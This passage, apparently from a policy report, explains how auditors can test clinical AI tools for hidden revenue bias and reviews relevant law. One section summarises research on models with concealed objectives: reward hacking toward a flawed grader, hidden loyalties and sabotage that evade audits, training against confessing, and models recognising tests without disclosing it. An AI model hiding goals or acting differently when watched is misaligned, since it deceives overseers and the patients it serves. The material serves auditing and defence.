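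Researchers already use paired cases to look for bias against groups of patients. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues asked ten models to rate, on a five-level scale, how urgently children in an emergency department needed care (*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, 2026). They then added one line to each case, such as the child's insurance status, and told the models to ignore details like this.

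With Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, adding a line about commercial insurance changed the urgency rating in 19.9 percent of 352 cases, and adding a line about having no insurance changed it in 19.6 percent. The totals are nearly equal, but the "uninsured" line raised the urgency in 5.1 percent of cases and the "insured" line in only 1.4 percent, so an auditor has to count increases and decreases separately. Even a line stating that the patient spoke English changed 19 percent of the ratings. Because adding any line can change the rating, a fair test compares two copies of a case that each name a payer.

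Aljohani and colleagues also used two checks that a revenue audit should copy. They ran each model five times on identical cases and dropped one whose five answers all matched in only 3.7 percent of cases. They also added facts that should change the rating, such as an active seizure, because a model that ignored every added line would look perfectly fair. A version of Qwen they had trained for the task raised its urgency rating appropriately in every seizure case, while the insurance lines changed its ratings in fewer than 9 percent of cases. For the sore knee, the equivalent added fact would be that the joint had locked after a fall.

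Other audits suggest how much a tool's answers may vary for reasons unrelated to revenue. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models changed their triage recommendations in response to clinically irrelevant changes in wording. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an audit of five commercial models in which switching the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of emergency triage decisions. It also cites an audit that found no harmful effect from insurance. These studies varied facts about the patient, not the deployer's earnings, so they support the method but don't show how often clinical tools favour revenue.

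### Differences that are legitimate

Payers differ in more than what they pay the clinic, so some changes in advice are proper.

| What differs between the copies | Should the advice differ? |
|---|---|
| One insurer won't cover a scan until the patient has tried six weeks of exercise | It may, if the tool gives the rule as the reason |
| The patient would pay $600 instead of $20 | It may, because the cost matters to the patient |
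| The clinic would earn $400 instead of losing $50 | No |
| The hospital owns the scanning centre, which is otherwise identical to a rival's | No |

The auditor can control for coverage rules and patient costs by making them the same in both copies. The auditor can also ask the tool separately what is medically best and what the insurer will approve. If only the approval answer changes with the insurer, the tool is probably just following the insurer's rules.

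To test whether the tool favours a supplier, the auditor can swap the suppliers' names between two copies of a test case. One copy offers a scan at the hospital's own centre two miles away or an independent centre five miles away. The other switches the names but leaves the distances, prices and waiting times in place. Wu and colleagues chose their sponsoring airlines at random for a similar reason. The auditor should also shuffle the order of the options. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026), which studies how the list of options shifts models' decisions on opioids, cites evidence that order alone can change an answer.

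Many tools never receive price data. Paired cases, like comparisons of real patients under different payers, miss a slant that applies to everyone, such as a lowered alert threshold, so a tool that passes them may still be slanted.

### Does the tool remove codes as readily as it adds them?

An auditor can test a medical coding tool by planting errors and seeing which ones it corrects. Real bills are a poor test because nobody knows which of their codes are false. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) used simulated patients because Medicare's records don't label upcoding.

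The auditor starts with 400 charts whose correct codes a panel has agreed on. The auditor deletes a code that the chart supports from 200 of the draft bills and adds an unsupported code to each of the other 200. Suppose the tool restores 160 of the missing codes but flags only 60 of the unsupported ones. At $780 a code, it has added $124,800 to the bills and removed $46,800. The planted errors had cancelled out, so the hospital would now overbill by a net $78,000.

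Such a gap can arise without any revenue motive. A tool can find support for adding a code in one sentence, but it has to read the whole chart before it can reject one. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to add plausible but unnecessary codes. In one case, a model misread an ordinary haemoglobin result as the haemoglobin A1c test for diabetes and coded the patient as diabetic.

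The auditor can separate these causes by planting some errors that affect the payment and others that don't. Both tools in this invented example treat paid codes the same way.

| | Missing codes added | Unsupported codes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A, codes that raise the payment | 80% | 30% |
| Tool A, codes that don't | 78% | 32% |
| Tool B, codes that raise the payment | 80% | 30% |
| Tool B, codes that don't | 45% | 65% |

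Tool A is bad at removing codes of any kind. It still inflates bills, and a hospital that knew this and did nothing would be negligent, but only Tool B's errors depend on how much a code pays. The best codes for this comparison raise the payment in some admissions and not in others, such as the code for kidney stones in diabetes and bypass patients, because the condition is equally easy to find in both.

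The auditor must check the entire chart before calling a planted code unsupported. In *LearnActCoder* (2026), an automated reviewer examined 1,028 disagreements between a coding system and the reference codes. In 24.9 percent of them, the reference code typically seemed to lack support in the discharge summary, but some of those conditions could be found elsewhere in the chart. The auditor should also record where each suggestion appears on the worklist, since staff may never reach a correct suggestion to remove a code if it is at the bottom.

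### Compared with what?

To find a slant that affects every patient equally, the auditor needs something to compare the tool with. This could be the vendor's default version or a neutral reference, in which a panel applies medical guidelines to each case. Suppose that, of 1,000 knee cases, the panel recommends a scan in 150, the vendor's default in 180 and the hospital's version in 240. The hospital's settings then account for 60 of the 90 extra scans and the vendor's design for 30. McNemar's test works here too, because every case goes through each version.

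The vendor designed its default to sell to hospitals, so the default isn't neutral. The underlying model also has leanings. In Basu's small study, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in a heart case and 3 in a cancer case, so a reference built for one specialty may not suit another.

Comparing a tool's billing codes with a single reference list can make a good tool look inaccurate. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (2026) compared the codes that two groups of coders assigned to the same 110 notes. Reviewers judged 89.8 percent of one group's codes and 86.4 percent of the other's defensible. Yet the two groups shared only 73 percent of their codes on an average note, or 77 percent after the reviewers removed the indefensible ones. A tool could therefore differ from a reference on about a quarter of the codes and be no worse than a human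 coder. Asking reviewers whether each code is defensible is fairer than counting mismatches.

Treatment advice also has cases in which either option is reasonable. If the panel accepts either a scan or exercise for 200 patients and the tool recommends the scan, which pays more, for 190 of them, no single recommendation is wrong. The auditor can then look at other evenly balanced cases in which the cautious option pays more. A tool that picks the better-paid option in both groups is favoring revenue, whereas one that always picks the more active treatment probably just has a general bias toward intervention.

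Whoever chooses the reference guideline can decide the test's result. In the growth hormone case, a hormone peak of 8 justified treatment under the usual US threshold but not under the one common elsewhere. A hospital would prefer the generous guideline and an insurer the strict one. Basu describes a medical AI symposium's proposal for labels that would disclose the values built into each AI model, including those related to business models. The symposium concluded that no existing organisation had all the expertise needed to run the labelling scheme.

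If there is no accepted guideline to judge the tool against, the auditor could let the hospital and the payer each choose one before anyone sees the tool's answers. If the tool recommends more scans than even the hospital's guideline does, the choice of guideline no longer matters. If it recommends more than one guideline but fewer than the other, the dispute is about medicine, and the audit can't settle it.

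The auditor should publish the test code along with the results. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, they found three ways the test could fail without any visible error, and the original paper's description did not rule out any of them. A deployer could reasonably reject an audit if the test cases did not reach the tool as intended.

### What the settings and contracts could prove

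The tests so far measure what the tool does. Evidence of why it does so usually requires access to the deployer's and vendor's records.

| Record | What to look for | What it could prove about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, with past versions | A sentence that favours the deployer's services or better-paid codes | That someone wanted the preference, though perhaps for a practical reason |
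| Alert thresholds | The calculation behind each one, and changes that followed a price change | A financial purpose, if the calculation includes revenue |
| Switched-off rules | Whether the missing rules are the unprofitable ones | Little by itself, unless someone recorded the reason |
| Tuning metrics | Revenue per prompt as a measure of success | That the company tuned for revenue, but not that the advice got worse |
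| Experiment logs | Which versions the company compared and which it kept | That the company knew about a harm and accepted it |
| Contracts | Fees tied to added revenue, sponsors' payments, promised returns | A motive, but not that anyone acted on it |

Experiment logs can be the most revealing evidence. Suppose a vendor tests two versions of a prompt. Reviewers agree with 90 percent of the first version's suggestions and 80 percent of the second's, but the second version brings in $340 a chart, compared with $300 for the first. If the vendor released the second version after seeing both the agreement rates and the revenue, it chose revenue over accuracy. The release would look negligent if the vendor had measured only revenue.

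When a hospital has switched off some reminders, an auditor needs to compare how many profitable and unprofitable ones are still on. If 27 of 30 profitable reminders are on but only 12 of 30 unprofitable ones are, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the hospital may have switched off more of the unprofitable reminders because doctors complained more about them. The auditor could check how often doctors dismissed each reminder before the hospital switched it off, and whether the hospital kept profitable ones that doctors dismissed just as often.

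An auditor can use marketing to decide which contracts to request. *Policy brief* quotes a July 2025 funding announcement in which the scribe vendor Ambience said its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". This is only a sales claim, so the auditor would request the contract to check whether the vendor's fee depends on revenue.

A lack of incriminating documents doesn't prove that a company kept revenue out of its tool's design. Practice Fusion's account director wanted the expected return kept out of the written proposal, and a hospital manager could be just as careful about what they put in writing when setting a threshold.

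### Goals that someone trained into the model

A vendor could also train a model to favour certain options, which would leave no instruction for auditors to read. No clinical tool is publicly known to have been trained this way, but AI researchers have tested whether auditors could find a goal that a model learned in training and conceals.

In 2025 Anthropic had four teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three could examine its internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The model had learned to please the automated grader used in training, even where the grader was wrong. For example, it recommended bottled water too often because of a flaw in how the grader scored answers, though an auditor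 might have suspected a sponsor.

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single AI agent given the same task found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were essential.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5 percent of the time, even with ten guesses. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58 percent. The average across all tools was only 22.2 percent on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the more effective of two kinds of training against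 confessing. Access to internals helped less here than in the earlier experiment, but an outside auditor would still need more access than an ordinary user has, because a hospital's chat window wouldn't allow the raw-text method.

An auditor looking for a revenue goal has the advantage of knowing who would benefit. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits did better when the auditor knew whom a model might favour, but still usually missed the loyalty. Failing to find a hidden goal through conversation is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. Checking the training data worked better, so an auditor should ask for any data the vendor used to adapt the model.

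Averages can also hide the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models. They had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work without concealing it. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but the automated summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts. In a revenue audit, the equivalent would be reading the individual suggestions worth the most money.

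### When the tool behaves differently under test

Volkswagen's software cut emissions only while it detected a test, so the results were accurate for the test but misleading about emissions on the road. Hospital staff could mislead an auditor in the same way by changing a tool's settings before an inspection. A language model might also respond differently to a case that looks like a test, even if nobody intended it to.

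Current models often recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Anthropic found internal signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company reported little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. These were safety tests, and they do not show that a clinical tool favours its deployer less when an auditor is watching.

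The best countermeasure is to replay real cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking real conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having a new model write a replacement. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real traffic and almost 100 percent of standard test sets.

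A hospital's auditor can also replay past cases and compare the tool's suggestions with its original ones, if the hospital logged them. Suppose the tool recommended scans for 24 percent of last month's knee patients, but for only 16 percent of the same patients when the auditor replays their cases. The tool may have detected that it was being tested, but the auditor should first check the version history, because an update could also explain the difference.

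Replay works only if the test system matches the live one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The prediction was too low mainly because the replay system differed from the live one. Changing the payer in a replayed case can also make the case look artificial. For example, a 70-year-old covered only by Medicaid would be unusual, so the auditor should choose patients who could plausibly have either payer.

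### An audit plan for one hospital's coding assistant

Hillcrest, another hypothetical hospital, uses an assistant that reads each chart before billing and suggests codes to add or remove. The vendor receives 20 percent of the added revenue. Hillcrest and a payer agree to an audit and each name two experienced coders, who together choose a fifth. The auditor saves a dated copy of the model version, instructions and settings, and everyone agrees in advance which results would clear the assistant.

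| Test | Material | Result that would clear the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 2,000 recent charts, unaltered | It suggests codes that raise the payment about as often as it did in live use, within 2 percentage points |
| Payer change | The same charts, once with a payer that pays by diagnosis group and once with one that pays a flat daily rate | A net shift of less than 2 points toward codes that raise the payment |
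| Symmetry | 800 missing codes and 800 unsupported ones, half of each affecting the payment | It adds and removes codes at rates within 10 points of each other, and any gap is no more than 10 points wider for codes that pay |
| Reference | Its suggestions on 300 random charts, plus the 50 worth the most money | The panel finds them defensible at least as often as the codes Hillcrest's own coders chose |
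| Records | Instructions, thresholds, rankings, tuning metrics, experiment logs and the contract | Nobody used revenue to choose, rank or tune the suggestions |

The payer test is simple for a coding tool because a chart supports the same diagnoses whoever pays. To pass, the assistant's entire 95 percent interval for the net shift must fall inside the agreed limit. Suppose 80 of the 2,000 pairs shift toward better-paid codes and 72 shift away. The net shift is 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.6, so the assistant passes. An audit of 100 pairs with 4 shifts toward better-paid codes and 3 away would also find no significant difference, but the assistant would not pass because the interval would run from about −4 to 6 points.

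The symmetry test would take the most work. Preparing the planted errors would take 800 hours, at half an hour for each of 1,600 charts. If the assistant added 82 percent of the missing codes and flagged 79 percent of the unsupported ones, the confidence interval for the 3-point gap would be about −1 to 7 points, within the 10-point limit.

Hillcrest could also use a mixed result to decide what to fix. If the assistant failed the symmetry test equally on paid and unpaid codes, the vendor would need to improve how the assistant finds unsupported codes, but the auditor would have no reason to allege a revenue goal. If it also failed the payer test, revenue would be the most likely explanation. If the records showed that the vendor had tuned for revenue but the assistant passed every other test, the tuning would have had no measurable effect, and Hillcrest should have the assistant retuned and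 tested again.

The vendor's 20 percent fee wouldn't by itself cause the tool to fail the audit, but it is a reason to repeat the audit often. Any clearance would apply only to the version the auditor saved. After a change to the model, the instructions or the payment rates, Hillcrest could rerun the replay and payer tests at little cost, because they need no new chart reviews. It could then repeat the symmetry test if either result had changed.

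## What must be disclosed, and who can inspect?

Hillcrest agreed to its audit, but no general US law would have forced it to let an outsider inspect its software. The two statutes behind most of the settlements described so far cover only some of the ways that revenue incentives enter a tool.

### Kickbacks, false bills and true codes

The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly pay or accept anything of value in return for recommending or ordering care that a federal health programme covers. It applied to Practice Fusion because Purdue had paid for the alert. A hospital that sets its own software to recommend its own scans pays no outsider, and the statute exempts what employers pay their employees for providing covered care.

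A vendor's percentage fee is a less clear-cut case. Prosecutors could argue that a hospital paying 20 percent of added revenue is paying the vendor to recommend the hospital's services. The argument is stronger for a tool that prompts doctors to order scans than for one that assigns billing codes to care already received.

The False Claims Act covers anyone who knowingly bills the government falsely. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the penalty is up to three times the loss plus more than $14,000 a claim. But the claim has to be false, and patients at the hypothetical Riverside hospital do have the kidney stones it looks for. Riverside's lawyers would probably start by citing the 2007 rule that redrew Medicare's payment groups. In that rule, the agency that runs Medicare wrote that it saw nothing wrong with hospitals "taking full advantage of coding opportunities"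 that the medical record supports.

Riverside faces more legal risk from the codes it never checks. A provider that learns of a Medicare overpayment generally has 60 days to return it, and knowingly keeping the money can violate the False Claims Act. If managers chose one-way software to avoid finding unsupported codes, that could count as deliberate ignorance. A federal appeals court accepted similar reasoning about insurers in the Swoben case, but the government would still have to show that particular codes were wrong.

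Bills that result from a tool's treatment advice can be hard to prove false. Medicare pays only for reasonable and necessary care, so a bill for a useless scan can be false. But a tool with a slightly low threshold for recommending scans will recommend ones that some competent doctors would order anyway. In *United States v. AseraCare*, a 2019 hospice case, a federal appeals court held that a reasonable difference of medical opinion doesn't by itself make a claim false. Another appeals court disagreed a year later.

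### The label that named the funder

Disclosure rules can cover legal conduct. The main US example comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets certification standards for electronic records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96 percent had it in 2021, according to the Federal Register (2025).

Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to show users 31 facts about it, including who built it, who paid for it and how well it performs. Tools that follow written rules have a shorter list, which includes the "funding source" for the technical work (ONC, *Decision support interventions*, 2025). According to an ONC explainer (2024), these duties apply only to tools that the record vendor supplies, so a coding assistant bought from another company might not be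 covered.

On October 28, 2026, ONC published a final rule that removes the label for predictive tools and the duty to manage their risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives December 28 as the effective date. It is less clear whether the rule also removes the older list for rule-based alerts. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC eliminated the paragraph containing both lists, but describes the change as one to predictive tools.

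Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for removing the labels: clinicians rarely opened them, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software, which is a good answer to the complaint that doctors ignored it. The discrimination rule is also no substitute for the label, because a tool that oversells scans to every patient equally doesn't discriminate.

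Still, the label was a weak defence against a revenue goal. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023) notes that certification rules already required software to let users see who had funded an alert. That requirement was in force when Practice Fusion ran its opioid alert, but doctors did not learn from it that Purdue had funded the alert. A label written by the vendor also would not reveal that a hospital had later lowered a threshold.

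Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. These terms would protect a hospital from its vendor, but they wouldn't protect patients or payers from a hospital that also wants the revenue.

### What a doctor can see under the FDA's exemption

A 2016 law spares some decision support software from FDA review by excluding it from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, to qualify, the software must let a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The same law separately excludes billing software, so a tool that only suggests billing codes doesn't need to meet this condition.

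The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers state the tool's intended use and patients, the inputs it needs, and how they built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. None of these disclosures would reveal that an alert threshold had been lowered from 20 to 12 percent for profit. The doctor could check the patient's estimated risk, the test results behind it and the validation study, and find no mistake.

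The revision also makes it harder for doctors to compare options. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of them. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, reports that the FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation if it is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. A list gives the doctor a chance to notice that exercise is missing, though Practice Fusion's menu of nine options shows that a list can also be slanted. Tools for urgent decisions benefit less from the exemption because, in the FDA's view, a doctor may not have time to review the basis for their recommendations. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't defined which decisions are urgent enough.

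### State and European law

Some US states regulate how insurers use AI to refuse care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal based on medical need, and the insurer's software must take account of the individual patient. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part, since September 2025. Regulators in both states can inspect the software.

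These laws would not have settled the nH Predict dispute. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, and states also can't regulate many large employers' self-funded plans. UnitedHealth already says its doctors decide every refusal. The laws also don't cover hospitals' tools, which are more likely to recommend too much care than too little.

The EU's AI Act is broader, but most of its relevant duties haven't started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include pricing health insurance and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare benefits. For AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. Private insurers' claims-handling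 software and tools that only suggest billing codes would probably fall in neither group.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and build in logging. Authorities will be able to demand the documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. That is much more access than any US health regulator routinely has. However, the Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a developer could document a tool thoroughly without recording what each recommendation earns the hospital.

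### The SEC's abandoned rule

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules close to a legal version of the margin test. They would have required brokers and investment advisers to examine whether the technology they used with investors took the firm's own interests into account. If it put those interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosing it would not have been enough. Firms would also have had to test the technology before using it and periodically afterwards.

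Critics objected most to the scope of the SEC's proposal, which covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function" that guides investment behaviour and could include a spreadsheet. They also argued that firms already had a duty to act in clients' best interests, and that some would drop useful tools to avoid the cost of testing them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

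The Schwab case partly supports the critics, because the SEC brought it under existing law. But the settlement came seven years after the robo-adviser launched, and testing before launch might have caught the problem. A medical version of the rule would face the same objection about scope, since every order form guides treatment. It could be limited to settings that the deployer can change and that affect choices between options with different profit margins.

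### Four proposals and their weak points

Human agents such as lawyers and estate agents owe their clients loyalty. In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) argue for the same duty for AI agents that shop or invest on people's behalf. They expect companies to object that loyal behaviour is too complex to specify, and they reply that a company's inability to ensure good faith is a reason not to deploy the agent. That reply is fair for shopping, where the agent can look for the cheapest flight that suits the traveller.

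In a hospital, the harder problem is deciding who the tool should be loyal to. An agent normally owes loyalty to whoever engaged it, which here is the hospital. If a statute copied agency law directly, it could treat an assistant that promotes the hospital's scanner as loyal. To prevent this, the statute would have to name the patient as the person owed the duty.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software, which doesn't respond to penalties as a person does. They would instead use the law to specify harms that AI agents should avoid, and they find that current alignment methods don't address loyalty or conflicts of interest. Developers could train and test models on both, but a hospital's instructions might still override the training.

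A second proposal is to make vendors disclose their fees and the metrics they use to tune their tools, but disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high gave more exaggerated advice if their conflict was disclosed, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A doctor told that a vendor earns a share of revenue would also struggle to know how far to discount the tool's prompts. Disclosure to a payer or an auditor is more promising, because they could use the information to decide which tools to test.

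Banning revenue-share pricing would remove the vendor's direct stake in each code. Medicare already bans percentage fees for billing agents that receive its payments on a provider's behalf, but the ban doesn't apply when Medicare pays the hospital directly. A wider ban would increase the hospital's stake, because the hospital keeps $624 of a $780 code under a 20 percent fee and the full $780 under a flat subscription. Small hospitals might also be unable to pay in advance.

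A contract could instead pay the vendor $156 for each code it correctly removes, as well as for each one it adds. The hospital would then lose $780 and owe the vendor's fee for each removal, so few hospitals would agree unless they feared liability under the False Claims Act or a payer insisted.

The last proposal, a compulsory independent audit with access to data, addresses the problem most directly. Its main weakness is that whoever picks and pays the auditor can look for a lenient one, then use the clean report against any payer who complains. A regulator could assign auditors and charge the industry for them. Cost would still be a problem, since preparing the symmetry test at Hillcrest took 800 hours. An auditor could test a vendor's default version once for all its customers, but would have to check each hospital's settings separately.

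### Who could look inside

| Inspector | Access | Independence from the deployer | Own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | Claims, and charts on request, but seldom the software | High | They save money by finding overbilling, not by finding missed codes or refused care |
| Regulators | Can compel records, and sometimes the software | High, unless the agency runs the programme | Budget savings, and avoiding embarrassment |
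| Whistleblowers | Whatever their jobs let them see | Low while employed | Usually 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers |
| Researchers | What the deployer or vendor allows | Depends on funding and data agreements | Publishable results, and future access |
| Embedded assessors | Close to an employee's | Depends on the contract | Reputation, and keeping the arrangement |

Payers have the best data for detecting a pattern but the least reason to report one that favours the hospital. They could require access to the software in their contracts with hospitals. A hospital could reasonably ask for the same access to the payer's tools.

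Regulators have the strongest legal powers, but they don't always publish what they find. In the first three months of its WISeR pilot, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. According to Nonalgorithmic, the public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. In Texas, the software approved 62 percent of requests, and clinician review raised the total to 84 percent. Clinicians therefore approved 58 percent of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). Auditors need this kind of figure, and the vendors' pay in this pilot depends partly on how much spending they prevent. The 58 percent isn't an error rate, though, because a cautious system might pass every doubtful request to a person.

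Whistleblowers exposed much of what is known about HMA and the insurers' chart reviews. They can explain why a company chose a setting, which auditors can't learn from claims data. But their complaints often stay sealed for years, and an employee who could collect a share of the recovery has a reason to describe an ambiguous setting as fraud. Researchers have less reason to exaggerate wrongdoing, but a vendor can decline to give them access.

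AI companies have recently tried working with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

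These assessors look for dangers from the most advanced models, not for revenue goals, and no clinical vendor is publicly known to have a similar arrangement. Such an arrangement could work well for a large coding vendor, because an assessor who stayed for months would see prompts being tuned and could compare the live system with the one under test. The terms would need to limit redaction more strictly than those at the AI companies, because a coding vendor would regard its fees and revenue per prompt as confidential, and an assessor would most need to publish those records.
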